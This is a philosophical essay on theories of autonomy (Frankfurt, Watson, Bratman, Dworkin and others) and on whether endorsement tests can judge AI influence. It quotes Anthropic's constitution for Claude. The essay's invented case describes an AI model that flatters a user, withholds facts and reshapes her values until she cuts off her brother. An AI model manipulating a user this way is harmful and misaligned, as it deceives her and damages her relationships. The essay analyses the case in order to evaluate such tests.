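# Theories of autonomy behind endorsement tests of AI influence

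## What an endorsement test asks

An endorsement test is a way of judging an influence on a person by whether that person endorses the change it made in them. The idea comes from philosophy, where it has been central to theories of personal autonomy since the 1970s. Personal autonomy roughly means governing oneself by one's own motives. The idea now also appears in guidance for AI systems. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave and which it also uses in training. On when users may rely on the model, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection".

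Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. The model can simply provide the code, unless the person has said that they want to improve their own skills or the model can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. The model can also give emotional support to someone who turns to it, but should show that it cares about their having other good sources of support. The wording doesn't settle whether a person's interest is evidence of what they would endorse or a separate standard that could override their endorsement. That wording may change, since Anthropic's accompanying announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, calls the constitution a living document and promises to keep an up-to-date version on the company's website.

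A passage on manipulation adds a second test, based on how the person would react to learning of the influence. Askell and colleagues define manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. They admit that the line between manipulative and respectful influence is hard to draw, and offer a rule of thumb. If the model would not be comfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out, that is "a red flag for manipulation". This test concerns the person's reaction to the influence itself, while the reliance sentence concerns the resulting habit. The model has to predict the reaction, since nobody asks the person. A red flag is only a warning, because people sometimes resent learning that a friend rehearsed a frank talk with them, even if everything the friend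 said was true, and sometimes don't mind real manipulation.

The same authors also hope that AI will help people "to reflect in ways they would endorse". Here the way people reflect, which the reliance sentence uses as the test, is itself something they could endorse or reject.

### Maya and her brother

An invented case shows how much these formulas leave open. Maya talks with an AI assistant most evenings for six weeks, mostly about her family. By the end she believes that her brother exploits her, and she wants to stop seeing him. Three versions of the story end with this same belief and desire but differ in how she came to them.

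- **Version A.** The assistant asked questions and gave her relevant facts, including facts that spoke for her brother.
- **Version B.** The assistant flattered her and left out the facts in his favour, for instance that he had repaid most of what he borrowed. Her values stayed as they were: she still thinks that people owe a good deal to their families.
- **Version C.** The assistant did all that it did in version B, and it also changed what she values. She used to put loyalty to family first. She now puts independence first, and so she approves of her new desire to be rid of him.

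Rules about means already rule out versions B and C. Askell and colleagues list selective emphasis as a way of creating a false impression, and they list flattery and fostering isolation among the things people often see as corrosive. An endorsement test instead leaves the verdict to Maya, so nobody has to decide beforehand which means are unacceptable. Whether the test can distinguish the three versions depends on how one interprets "a person would endorse on reflection", which leaves at least three things unspecified.

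One question is which Maya should judge. It could be Maya as she is today, as she was before the first conversation, as she will be in a year, or an improved Maya who is calmer and knows more than the real one ever will. In version C the choice decides the result, because today's Maya approves of the new desire, while the Maya of six weeks ago would probably have been appalled by it. The earlier Maya had not yet been influenced by the assistant, but she might have been appalled in version A too, simply because she had not yet thought about the facts. A rule that always favoured the earlier person would condemn every change of mind that came as a surprise.

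The phrase "on reflection" also does not specify what the judge knows. Maya can reflect for months on what she remembers of the conversations, but in version B those memories are lopsided, so more reflection may only make her surer. If someone tells her about the repaid loans, her belief may collapse. If someone instead shows her how the assistant picked its facts, but tells her nothing new about her brother, she has reason to distrust the belief but cannot yet tell whether it is false. A test could supply facts about the brother, facts about the assistant, or both. It could also try to give her everything relevant, including a sense of what life without him would be like, which is far harder to convey.

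Maya might also be judging the new attitude, the process that led to it, or the outcome, meaning the life she has after acting on it. Her verdicts on these can differ. If her brother really was exploiting her, she may resent the flattery in version B and still be glad to have realised it. In version A, she may have no complaint about the conversations but still regret the estrangement. A questionnaire item such as "Are you happy with how the assistant influenced you?" doesn't distinguish between the attitude, the process and the outcome.

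### Beliefs, desires and values

Maya's case involves several new attitudes. "Attitude" here covers any desire, preference, value or belief that an influence may have changed, and the differences between these matter for an endorsement test.

A belief is about how things are, so it can be true or false. Maya's brother either exploits her or does not (allowing for some vagueness in "exploits"), and evidence such as the loan repayments bears on the answer. Endorsing a belief means, more or less, thinking it true on the evidence one has, whether or not one is pleased to hold it.

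A desire inclines a person to do something or bring something about. It can't be true or false, though it may rest on a belief that can be. People can disapprove of their own desires, as smokers trying to quit do, and they can want incompatible things at once. For example, Maya could want never to see her brother again and also miss him.

A value is more settled than a desire. It is a view of what is worth caring about, and people use their values to assess their desires and sometimes overrule them. Maya's loyalty to family was a value in this sense because she used it to decide which of her passing resentments to take seriously.

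The distinction explains why version C is the hard one. In version B the desire rests on a belief, so correcting the belief may be enough to remove the desire. In version C the desire also rests on a value. Maya could learn that her brother repaid the money, accept that he never exploited her, and still want to drop him because she now thinks that family ties hold people back. At that point she may have no false beliefs left to correct. If something is still wrong, it lies in how she came to have the value, in the value itself, or in how she would see it if she knew more.

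### Autonomy, competence and authenticity

The problem might be that the desire, though in Maya's head, is not fully hers. Theories of personal autonomy try to explain this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines personal autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person, living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that do not come from manipulative or distorting outside forces. This differs from moral autonomy in Immanuel Kant's sense, which is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. Personal autonomy can concern any part of life, including whom to have dinner with.

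Autonomy is also separate from freedom of action. Freedom depends on whether anything stops a person from doing what she wants and, on some accounts, whether she has the resources to do it. Autonomy concerns the wants themselves. Maya is equally free in all three versions, since nobody forces her to see her brother or to stay away. Checking that the assistant never coerced her and left all her options open would therefore miss what went wrong in versions B and C. A person can also be autonomous without being free. If Maya in version A shared a flat with her brother and could not afford to move out, her desire to leave could be entirely her own even though she was not free to act on it.

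Some philosophers, including Gerald Dworkin, treat autonomy as a feature of a person as a whole. Others also apply the word to single traits and motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who may be autonomous in general but helpless about cigarettes. An endorsement test has to use the word in this local sense, because it concerns one changed attitude at a time. It also has to set how much autonomy to require. Basic autonomy is the minimal standing of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, and most adults have it. Ideal autonomy means being as authentic and as free of distorting influence as possible, which nobody may achieve. Maya keeps her basic autonomy even in version C, so a test that required only basic autonomy would pass everything. Version A would fail a test that required ideal autonomy, as would most of what parents, teachers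 and friends do to one another. The useful standard lies somewhere between the two, and much of the dispute among the theories is about where.

Most accounts of autonomy contain two kinds of conditions. Competence conditions require that a person be able to think rationally and control what she does, and that she be free of debilitating illness and systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions are those an attitude must meet to count as her own. They usually include endorsement, understood as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and values and to identify with them. An endorsement test has to consider competence first, because if Maya were in the middle of a psychotic episode, her approval of the new desire would count for little, however she came to have it. But competence alone can't distinguish the three versions, because leaving out a fact doesn't damage anyone's ability to reason,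 and a person with new values can be as clear-headed as she was with the old ones.

Not everyone accepts that autonomy requires endorsement. Bernard Berofsky and others treat autonomy as a set of competences, above all the ability to choose deliberately and to respond to reasons. On that view, the question is whether Maya can still take in a good reason for seeing her brother when someone offers one, and her approval of her own desire has no special authority. Even these accounts include critical reflection among the competences, though, so they differ less from endorsement theories than they first seem to.

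### Theories that set no limits on content

A quick test would be to ask whether an autonomous person could want what Maya ended up wanting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* classifies theories by whether they allow this test. A content-neutral, or procedural, theory counts an action as autonomous if the person has endorsed it through critical reflection, whatever she values. A substantive theory also requires her to hold some particular value or values. A related version requires substantive independence, meaning that other people must not constrain her as she forms her desires and plans, even if she freely chose that constraint. A woman who enters a convent and takes a vow of obedience, knowing what it involves, could satisfy a procedural theory but fail this requirement.

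Most accounts of personal autonomy are content-neutral, and there is a practical reason to prefer them for a test of AI influence. The same assistant talks to people who think duty to kin comes before almost everything and to people who don't. A substantive test would have to favor one group's values over the other's. It could also give perverse results. If autonomy required a person to prize her own independence, Maya in version C would count as more autonomous after the manipulation than before it, because the assistant taught her to prize independence. Askell and colleagues want the model to serve people's long-term wellbeing without imposing its own notion of what is good for different individuals, and they worry that a system that talks to so many people could have an outsized effect on society by nudging them towards its views. A test that favored one way of life would reward the same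 kind of nudging.

Defenders of substantive theories object that a content-neutral procedure cannot explain why people care about autonomy. Some of them propose a weakly substantive theory, which relies only on values that reasonable people of different outlooks could share. A content-neutral test also excludes a good deal of evidence. If Maya wants to cut off her brother, the test cannot count the content of that desire against it, however sad it looks from outside. The result then depends on who judges, what they know and what they are judging, and three families of theory specify these differently.

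Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin began the hierarchical accounts, which Gary Watson and Michael Bratman reworked. On these accounts, a person's desire is her own if it is backed by something in her present psychology that has more authority, such as a desire to be moved by that desire, a value or a standing commitment. On historical accounts, such as those of John Christman and Alfred Mele, it matters how she came to have the attitude. Christman's test is whether she would repudiate it after reflecting on how it arose. Full-information accounts, from Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, are theories of rational desire and of a person's good more than of autonomy. They are based on what she would want, or would want her actual self to want, if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error.

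## Endorsement as a higher-order desire or a standing value

Hierarchical accounts of autonomy grew out of the theory of free will in Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Watson (1982) reprinted the paper in *Free Will* with his own 1975 reply, "Free Agency". Frankfurt wanted to explain what distinguishes persons from other creatures that have desires and make choices. He did not offer his theory as an account of autonomy, but writers on autonomy have since adopted it as one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. His theory is still the simplest way to make sense of the idea that a person can have a desire and yet disown it.

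### Frankfurt's two levels of desire

Frankfurt starts with first-order desires, which are desires to do something or not to do it. He uses "desire" broadly. People can have a desire without feeling anything, without knowing about it, or while sincerely denying it, and they can have several that conflict. A person's will, in his sense, is the desire that moves them to act, or would move them if they acted. This can differ from what they intend. If someone firmly intends to work all evening but the desire to watch television proves stronger, that desire is their will.

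People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt thinks other animals don't form them, although some seem to deliberate and make decisions.

A person can have a second-order desire to want something without also wanting to act on that want. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to have a real desire for the drug, one that would incline him to take it. But he doesn't want to take the drug, and he may sensibly arrange things so that he can't get any.

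By contrast, a man may want his desire to concentrate on his work to move him to act, not just to be one desire among others. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, meaning a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. This man must already want to concentrate, since otherwise he would have no such desire to act on, whereas the physician can want a craving he does not yet have.

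Frankfurt needs this distinction because he thinks that having second-order volitions makes someone a person. It also matters for an endorsement test, because someone can be glad to have found out what a temptation feels like and still not endorse giving in to it.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt illustrates the role of second-order volitions with three addicts who have the same physiological condition and cannot resist the drug. They can differ only in how they relate to the craving.

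Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should prevail, though it never does. Both desires are his in the ordinary sense, but by forming this volition he makes the desire to refrain more truly his own and withdraws from the desire for the drug, which Frankfurt calls identifying with a desire. Frankfurt means the case to show how someone can act on his own desire and still truthfully say that it moved him against his will.

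Another addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, a creature with no second-order volitions. Animals that have desires are wantons, as are very young children and perhaps some adults. The wanton addict can reason carefully about how to get the drug, and he may want both to take it and to refrain, just as the unwilling addict does. But he has no preference about which desire he acts on. So conflicting desires alone can't be what troubles the unwilling addict, because the wanton can have the same conflict without caring how it turns out. The case also shows that intelligence is not enough to make a desire one's own in Frankfurt's sense.

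Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving faded he would try to renew it. Frankfurt says the addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. Yet Frankfurt also says he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", since he wants the craving to move him, and that he may be morally responsible for taking it. If Frankfurt is right, a desire that an influence gave someone may still be their own, even if they could never get rid of it.

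The willing addict's approval makes no difference to what he does, though, so one may doubt that it matters so much. Eleonore Stump's *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (1988) restates Frankfurt's full conditions for a free will. The person must have second-order volitions, act on desires that don't clash with them, and act on those desires because of them, so that different volitions would have led her to act on different desires. The willing addict fails the last condition. Without that condition, an endorsement test requires only that the desire and the endorsement match. A test that included it would have to establish what a person would do if she stopped endorsing the desire, which is much harder to find out than whether she endorses it now.

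Forming a second-order volition need not involve struggle or forethought, since some people act kindly when they want to be kind without ever thinking about it. The volition also need not be a moral judgement. Frankfurt says a person may even be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming one, because it can rest on anything or nothing. But a person can fail to form one if her second-order desires conflict and she can't resolve the conflict. She may then have no preference about which first-order desire should move her. In that case she neither endorses the desire nor rejects it, and a test that allowed only those two answers would misdescribe her.

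### What it means to identify with a motive

Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, held that a person is autonomous only if he identifies with the influences that motivate him and assimilates them to himself. He also required the process of identifying to meet certain conditions, which he called procedural independence. On this view, a person reflecting on a motive asks whether she wants to be the kind of person who acts on it. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, notes that this directs her attention to her character more than to any particular action.

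A lot depends here on the meaning of "identify". Christman argued in *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), a survey of the literature on autonomy, that it can mean acknowledging that one has a desire or approving of having it. Acknowledging is too easy, since a smoker can admit that she craves cigarettes, and someone who learns that a hypnotist planted a desire in him can admit that he now has it. Approving is too demanding, because most people have traits that they dislike but that are plainly theirs. A woman who has been impatient for forty years and regrets it doesn't act on an alien force whenever she interrupts someone. If autonomy required approval of all one's desires, Christman writes, "I would have to be perfect (in my own eyes)".

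Several philosophers have tried to define identification better. Robert Young modeled it on Sigmund Freud's idea of identifying with another person, which is roughly imagining that person from the inside. Christman replies that identification in Freud's sense can happen entirely unconsciously, so it is no less mysterious than what it was supposed to explain. Galen Strawson proposed a notion of integration, on which a desire belongs to someone if he sees its role in bringing about the action as his own role. This requires more than noticing a desire, but it doesn't require approving of it. An addict who had stopped distinguishing between himself and his craving would count as identifying with it.

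The most useful reply comes from Bernard Berofsky, who distinguished endorsing a motive from appropriating it. Someone appropriates a motive by accepting it as part of who she is, perhaps with regret. Vice thinks that identification requires no more than this, as long as it also meets Dworkin's procedural condition. This excludes alienation, in which people feel driven by forces they can't control, or feel that their motives don't reflect the kind of person they hope to be. The impatient woman has appropriated her impatience, while the unwilling addict has not appropriated his craving, so the account classifies both cases correctly.

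Appropriation is less satisfactory as a test of influence, because people get used to things. Someone who hated how often he checked his phone may shrug a year later and say that's just how he is. He has appropriated the habit, though neither it nor its source has improved. A test based on appropriation would therefore give a more favorable result the longer one waited.

The objection to approval, on the other hand, is weaker against a test of influence than against a theory of autonomy. A theory of autonomy has to account for lifelong faults, but a test of influence covers only attitudes that the influence may have changed. If an influence leaves someone with a trait she would rather not have, it seems reasonable to count that against the influence. The main exception is unwelcome truth. A person can learn something painful about a friend, want to end the friendship, and wish that she didn't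 want to. She doesn't approve of her new desire, but there may have been nothing wrong with how she came to have it.

Frankfurt's own definition partly avoids the dilemma. A second-order volition is a preference about which desire should move one to act, which is different from both acknowledging a desire and approving of it. A man can want ambition to drive him this month because his rent is due, without approving of ambition. But the definition still implies that the woman who would prefer not to act on her impatience is alienated from it, which seems too strong.

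### Dworkin's change of mind

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin gave up the requirement of identification in 1988, partly because of objections like these. He instead required "the capacity to raise the question" of whether one identifies with the reasons for which one acts, along with some ability to change one's preferences and act on the result. Scott, in a thesis on informed consent, observes that on Dworkin's early view even a slave's decision could be fully autonomous if her desires fitted together, whereas the later view also requires that she be able to act on her decision.

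Vice sets out other reasons Dworkin had for the change. He saw autonomy as a feature of a person's life over a long period, whereas identification can come and go within an afternoon. He also thought brainwashing is objectionable more because it interferes with the victim's ability to accept or reject motives than because of the particular motives it leaves him with.

Scott raises another objection to the early view. A young woman wants to take the contraceptive pill because it is effective, but her Catholic upbringing makes her wish she didn't want to. Her levels of desire conflict, so on the early view her decision to take the pill is not autonomous. If she then drops her second-order desire simply because she is tired of the quandary, the early view counts the same decision as autonomous. Scott objects that identifying with a decision involves one's values, which one can't change at will.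 The example also shows that changing either a desire or an endorsement can bring the two into line. Someone who wants to influence another person could use either method.

The capacity view also has a problem, because people may never use the capacity. Vice points out that someone could be able to question all her motives but never do so, and could have no real control over her life or be thoroughly alienated from what moves her. Vice concludes that it matters whether people actually identify with their motives. The capacity view is also too general for judging a single changed attitude, since a person may accept one motive and reject another while her capacity to question them stays the same. An endorsement test therefore has to use something like Dworkin's earlier view, despite the difficulties in saying what "identify" means.

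### Watson's values

Gary Watson agreed with Frankfurt that people's own desires can get in the way of what they really want, but he doubted that higher-order desires explain this. A desire about a desire is only one more desire, he argued, and a person might care about it no more than the wanton cares about his cravings. In "Free Agency", Watson proposed instead that what a person really wants depends on what they think is worth doing.

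He takes the idea from Plato. For Plato, judging something good already involves wanting it, so reason is a source of motivation. Hunger, lust, anger and fear are separate sources, since they make people want things regardless of whether they judge those things good. David Hume, by contrast, held that reason establishes facts and works out how to get what one wants, but does not provide the wants.

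Two of Watson's examples show that people can want something they don't value at all. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The mother sees nothing good in drowning the child, not even some small good that stronger reasons outweigh. More often, people value what they want, but less than the strength of the desire would suggest.

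For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, define "the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". He admits that few people have worked out such a conception. Her values form what he calls her standpoint and, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judgements about what to do, all things considered. She can reject any of her values from the standpoint of the others, but she can't reject them all at once and still have a point of view from which to judge. Her action is unfree if a motive independent of this standpoint makes her act against her judgement. So Watson's test for a desire is whether she acts on it because she judges the action worth doing.

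People deciding what to do usually consider their options, not their own desires, and Watson thinks that second-order volitions mostly follow from judgements about those options. If a woman decides that she ought to visit a sick friend, her reasons for going are also reasons to want to be moved by her desire to go. Stump's *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* combines the two accounts by requiring a second-order volition to rest on some view that the first-order desire is good to act on. The reasoning behind that view may be hasty, ill-informed or unconscious, so the combination makes endorsement more intelligible but not much more reliable.

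Watson also gives two warnings about what people say they value. First, a desire can temporarily colour a person's judgement, much as alcohol can, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. Second, upbringing can leave someone with feelings that sound like values. He may feel guilty at the thought of moving away from his family, or still call divorce wicked, even though he no longer sees any reason to stay near them or remain married. Watson treats such feelings as he treats hunger, and doesn't count them as part of the person's standpoint unless the person still stands by the judgement.

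### Bratman's plans and policies

Watson allowed that people may face conflicts that their values can't resolve. Michael Bratman says more about how people proceed in such cases. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he argues that a theory of human action must take account of the fact that people reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and see themselves as agents whose projects extend over time. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he agrees with Frankfurt that self-government depends on where the person stands. He locates this standpoint largely in her plans and general policies, including policies about how much weight to give various considerations when deciding.

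Plans are more than strong desires. Once someone has decided to take a law degree, she stops treating it as an open question, starts working out how to pay for it, and rules out jobs that would leave her no time to study. A policy can similarly settle how someone treats a motive. A man whose policy is to ignore his wounded pride when he negotiates still feels the pride, but he no longer treats it as a reason.

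An example Bratman takes from Jean-Paul Sartre shows what this adds. A young man has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French forces. He values both and can't compare them. He decides to stay, but later decides to fight. At each moment he acts on a value he holds, so he governs himself at that moment. But Bratman thinks that by switching, the young man governs himself less over time than if he had kept to his first decision. Not every change has this effect. If new information gives a law student conclusive reason to switch from criminal law to tort law, keeping to her old plan would be mere stubbornness.

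Plans also have to leave the person in charge when the time comes to act. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can't steer towards the sirens. This is a clever way to manage himself, but Bratman doesn't count it as self-government over time, because Ulysses blocks his own self-government when the sirens call. Bratman compares self-government over time to several people acting together. A woman who decides in the afternoon how to answer questions at an evening interview, and then follows through, coordinates her earlier and later selves much as partners coordinate with each other.

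### One motive, three verdicts

An invented example shows how the three accounts can disagree. Late one evening Ruth reads an email in which a colleague takes credit for her work. She is angry and wants to send a cutting reply to the whole office.

Ruth has been timid all her life and is sick of it. For once, she wants her anger to move her. On Frankfurt's account, she endorses the desire to send the reply, so the desire is her own. But when she is calm, Ruth thinks that humiliating people is never worth doing, and she hasn't abandoned this view. On Watson's account, her desire is therefore independent of her standpoint, as the squash player's urge was. Ruth also has a policy of waiting until morning before she sends an angry message, and then letting any anger that remains count as a reason. On Bratman's account, the desire does not have her backing tonight, but it may in the morning if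 she is still angry.

An ordinary person like Ruth may hold all these attitudes at once. A defender of Watson could say that her wish to act angrily is just another impulse and that her calm judgement shows what she really values. A defender of Frankfurt could answer that people often state principles they no longer care about, and that Ruth's rule against humiliating anyone may be part of the timidity she wants to lose. Deciding between them requires knowing whether she still stands by the rule or merely feels bound by it. So the question "does she endorse it?" has no single answer until someone specifies whether endorsement is a higher-order desire, a value or a plan.

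### Who endorses, and under what conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) classes all three accounts as coherentist, because each requires a motive to cohere with the person's own point of view. All three use her point of view at the time she acts. If Maya ignores her brother's call on Sunday, what counts is what she wants, values or plans that day, not what she wanted earlier or what she would want if she were wiser and knew about the repaid loans. Bratman's account covers a longer stretch of time, but it still uses the plans she actually has at each point.

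The conditions on her endorsement are weak. She must be able to reason, because Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions require it. She must not be so torn that she has no settled stance, and Frankfurt later required that she identify with the desire wholeheartedly. Watson needs her to be calm and honest with herself, and Bratman needs her plans and policies to be coherent enough to make clear where she stands. But it doesn't matter how she acquired the endorsing attitude, or whether it is rational or well informed.

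Frankfurt accepted the consequence about origins. He saw no contradiction in someone else being responsible, even morally responsible, for a person's having a free will. He also imagined a willing addict whom another person had deliberately made an addict. He held that both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on a light. Dworkin is the exception, because procedural independence makes it matter how a person came to identify with a motive. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) accordingly calls Frankfurt's and Bratman's views structural and Dworkin's procedural.

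These accounts can't distinguish version A of Maya's story, in which the conversation is fair, from version B, which involves flattery and hidden facts. Her new desire to break with her brother is the same in both, and so are her old values. If she thinks her duty to her family ends where exploitation begins, she will probably endorse the desire. She may instead think that duty never ends, and wish she could stop wanting to break with him. Either way, her verdict will be the same in A and B, because the only relevant difference between them is whether her picture of her brother is accurate.

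Version C, in which the assistant also led Maya to put independence before family loyalty, passes more easily. She wants to be moved by her desire to be rid of her brother, which is enough for Frankfurt, and she judges that she should leave him, which is enough for Watson. If she still feels a pang when she thinks of him alone at Christmas, Watson can treat it as a leftover of her upbringing, like the guilt of the man who no longer sees any reason to live near his family.

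Bratman's account gives the same answer if Maya has now settled on a policy of putting her own freedom first, because her present standpoint then supports the desire. She has broken with old plans and policies. Perhaps she used to give her relatives' needs extra weight and had meant to spend Christmas with her brother. This break may reduce how far she governs herself over time, but she would break with the same Christmas plan in version A. If she hasn't yet adopted a new policy, version C could fail for the moment, but it would pass as soon as her policies caught up with her new values.

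The test can therefore rank the versions in the wrong order. In version A, Maya may be unable to endorse a desire she formed through honest conversation, because it conflicts with her loyalty. In version C, the assistant has removed that obstacle. Watson later recognized this problem in his introduction to the 1982 volume, where he asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might not also have effective second-order volitions. He concludes that Frankfurt's distinctions explain compulsive desires but not indoctrination, and adds in a footnote that the same applies to his own account.

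## The regress objection and manipulated endorsement

Watson's question about *Brave New World* is one of three related objections to hierarchical accounts. The regress objection is that endorsement has no natural stopping point. The authority objection is that a desire doesn't represent a person's own standpoint just because it is about another desire. The manipulation objection is that someone who can give a person a desire can also make her endorse it. All three concern the endorsing attitude, so they are easy to confuse, but most replies answer one and leave another unanswered.

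### The three arguments

The regress objection turns the basic idea of hierarchical accounts against itself.

1. A desire is a person's own only if she endorses it.
2. To endorse a desire is to have a higher-order desire in its favour.
3. A higher-order desire can make another desire her own only if it is her own too.

The first premise implies that the higher-order desire needs endorsement too. That takes a third-order desire, which needs a fourth-order one, and so on. Nobody has an endless series of desires, so nobody would have any desires of their own. Since this is absurd, a defender has to reject one of the premises.

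The third premise looks easiest to reject, which would mean that a second-order desire needs no further backing. A desire that may be alien to the person would then determine which of her other desires are hers. If there is no more reason to count a smoker's wish to quit as hers than to count her craving as hers, it is unclear why the wish should determine whether the craving is hers.

This leads to the authority objection, which has two premises. The first is that whatever determines which desires are a person's own must have some standing that ordinary desires lack. The second is that being about another desire doesn't give a desire that standing. The second premise rests on Watson's complaint that a desire about a desire is only one more desire, so adding it to an inner conflict just increases the number of competing desires.

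Irving Thalberg and Marilyn Friedman took the objection further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites them, among others, for the point that oppression or manipulation can distort people's reflective judgements about themselves as much as their everyday decisions. In Friedman's version, a person's higher-order attitude may itself be the product of their upbringing. Suppose a man grew up in a house where rest counted as laziness. Whenever he wants to take a Sunday off, he wishes he didn't want to. On Frankfurt's account, he identifies with the wish and is alienated from his desire to rest. But he may have absorbed that wish from his father, and the desire to rest may be more his own.

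The manipulation objection needs a longer argument.

1. On a hierarchical account, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it in the right way.
2. Endorsements have causes, just as desires do, and other people can be among those causes.
3. So someone with enough influence over a person could give her both a desire and the right kind of endorsement of it.
4. A person who got both from a manipulator doesn't govern herself when she acts on them.

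If this is right, endorsement isn't enough for autonomy, though it may still be necessary. The argument works equally well whatever endorsement consists in, including Watson's values and Bratman's policies, because other people can influence those too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* gives the usual example of a hypnotist who implants in someone a whole structure of attitudes that satisfies the account. The entry also describes more realistic cases. Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and counts her own interests as less important than his whenever she forms any. Andrea Westlund observes that she seems to identify wholeheartedly with her deference. Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who has many friends and good marks but feels bad about her looks. She spends a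 great deal of time and money on them because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance. Philosophers disagree about whether people like these lack autonomy, but the cases make it hard to deny that outside influences can shape endorsements as well as desires.

Frankfurt would reject the fourth premise, because he held that the origins of an attitude don't matter. His replies therefore deal mainly with regress and authority.

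### Decisive commitment

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in his 1971 paper. He allowed that people can have desires of the third order and higher, with no theoretical limit. But he thought that repeatedly refusing to identify with any desire until one has formed a further desire about it leads toward destroying oneself as a person, and he called this tendency "humanization run wild".

Frankfurt answers that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by identifying decisively with a first-order desire. A man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work may want this without reservation or conflict. If someone asks whether he wants to want it, he can say the question doesn't arise. Frankfurt thinks it makes little difference whether we say the commitment implicitly generates an endless series of confirming desires or makes questions about higher-order desires pointless.

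This plausibly describes how people stop. The man doesn't need a third-order desire before he can work, and it would be odd to call him indifferent to his second-order volition only because he has never thought about it. But Watson replied that if a decisive commitment is just a refusal to go any higher, stopping there is arbitrary. If it is something more, the commitment provides the explanation and the hierarchy is unnecessary, because people could commit themselves directly to courses of action.

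Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, similarly finds the solution makeshift. He argues that Frankfurt never explains what entitles a higher-order volition to overrule other desires, if its authority comes only from its role in blocking the regress. Decisive commitment therefore deals with the regress as a practical problem but doesn't answer the authority objection. It doesn't address manipulation either, since people can be firmly committed to what others have drilled into them. For example, a recruit whom a sect has trained for years may also say that whether he wants to want to obey is a question that doesn't arise.

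Finding an attitude that nobody could disown would also stop the regress. Watson's values come close, but a person can still reject any particular one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy considers a more promising candidate, the desire to have enough power to determine one's own motives. But if this desire motivates everything a person does, it also motivates the actions she fails to govern, so it can't distinguish those actions from the ones she governs.

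### Wholeheartedness

Frankfurt tried again in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987). In the reconstruction Rostbøll gives in *Freedom as Satisfaction* (2004), Frankfurt now concedes that being of a higher order isn't enough to give a desire authority. He also separates two kinds of inner conflict. In the first, a person's second-order volition conflicts with the desire that moves him, as with the unwilling addict. In the second, a person's higher-order volitions conflict with one another, so she is divided about what she wants to be moved by. A volition has authority only if the person is wholehearted about it, meaning that she is not divided in this second way.

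Frankfurt uses arithmetic to explain how reflection can end without being arbitrary. A person can check a calculation as often as she likes, but at some point she adopts the result without reservation, because she believes that no further accurate check would change her mind. Stopping then is not arbitrary, because she has no conflicting results and no doubts. In the same way, a person who has no conflict or doubt about a desire can decide in its favour, and Frankfurt holds that this decision makes the desire fully her own.

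This is a better answer to the regress than the one from 1971, because it gives a reason for stopping. But a sum has the same correct answer for everyone, and it is much less clear that there is a correct answer about which desires to be moved by. Checking also helps only if the checks don't all repeat the same mistake. A child who has learned that seven eights are fifty-four will get the same wrong total every time. Maya may be in a similar position in version C. Whenever she reconsiders her desire to be rid of her brother, she relies on the values that the assistant gave her, so each review confirms the last.

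A defender could read "decisive" more strictly, so that a commitment counts as decisive only if there are objectively good reasons for it, whatever the person knows or wants. If Maya's new values are mistaken, this stricter reading might expose the mistake. Christman rejects this proposal in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) because it would separate autonomy from the decisions and judgements of actual people. A person could then count as governing herself by reasons she had never considered and might not accept.

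Frankfurt answers the authority objection by saying that the decision makes the person who she is. He means only that people can take responsibility for traits they already have, not that they can give themselves any character they like. Rostbøll, following Bratman, objects that people sometimes make decisions they don't identify with. If so, a decision needs something else to give it authority.

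Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, discusses a different objection, from David Velleman. Freud's patient the Rat Man both loved and hated his father, but he acknowledged the love and repressed the hatred. Velleman argues that this separation made him ill, and that Frankfurt recommends much the same thing as a cure for ambivalence. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire in the unconscious, whereas a person can refuse to identify with a desire he is fully aware of. That seems right, but Velleman also suspects that people who identify with some of their motives are describing the person they would like to be. Peeters imagines a schoolboy who is jealous of a rival's higher mark and decides to identify with his desire to congratulate the rival. He may do this mainly because he doesn't want to look like a bad loser, to others or to himself.

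### Satisfaction

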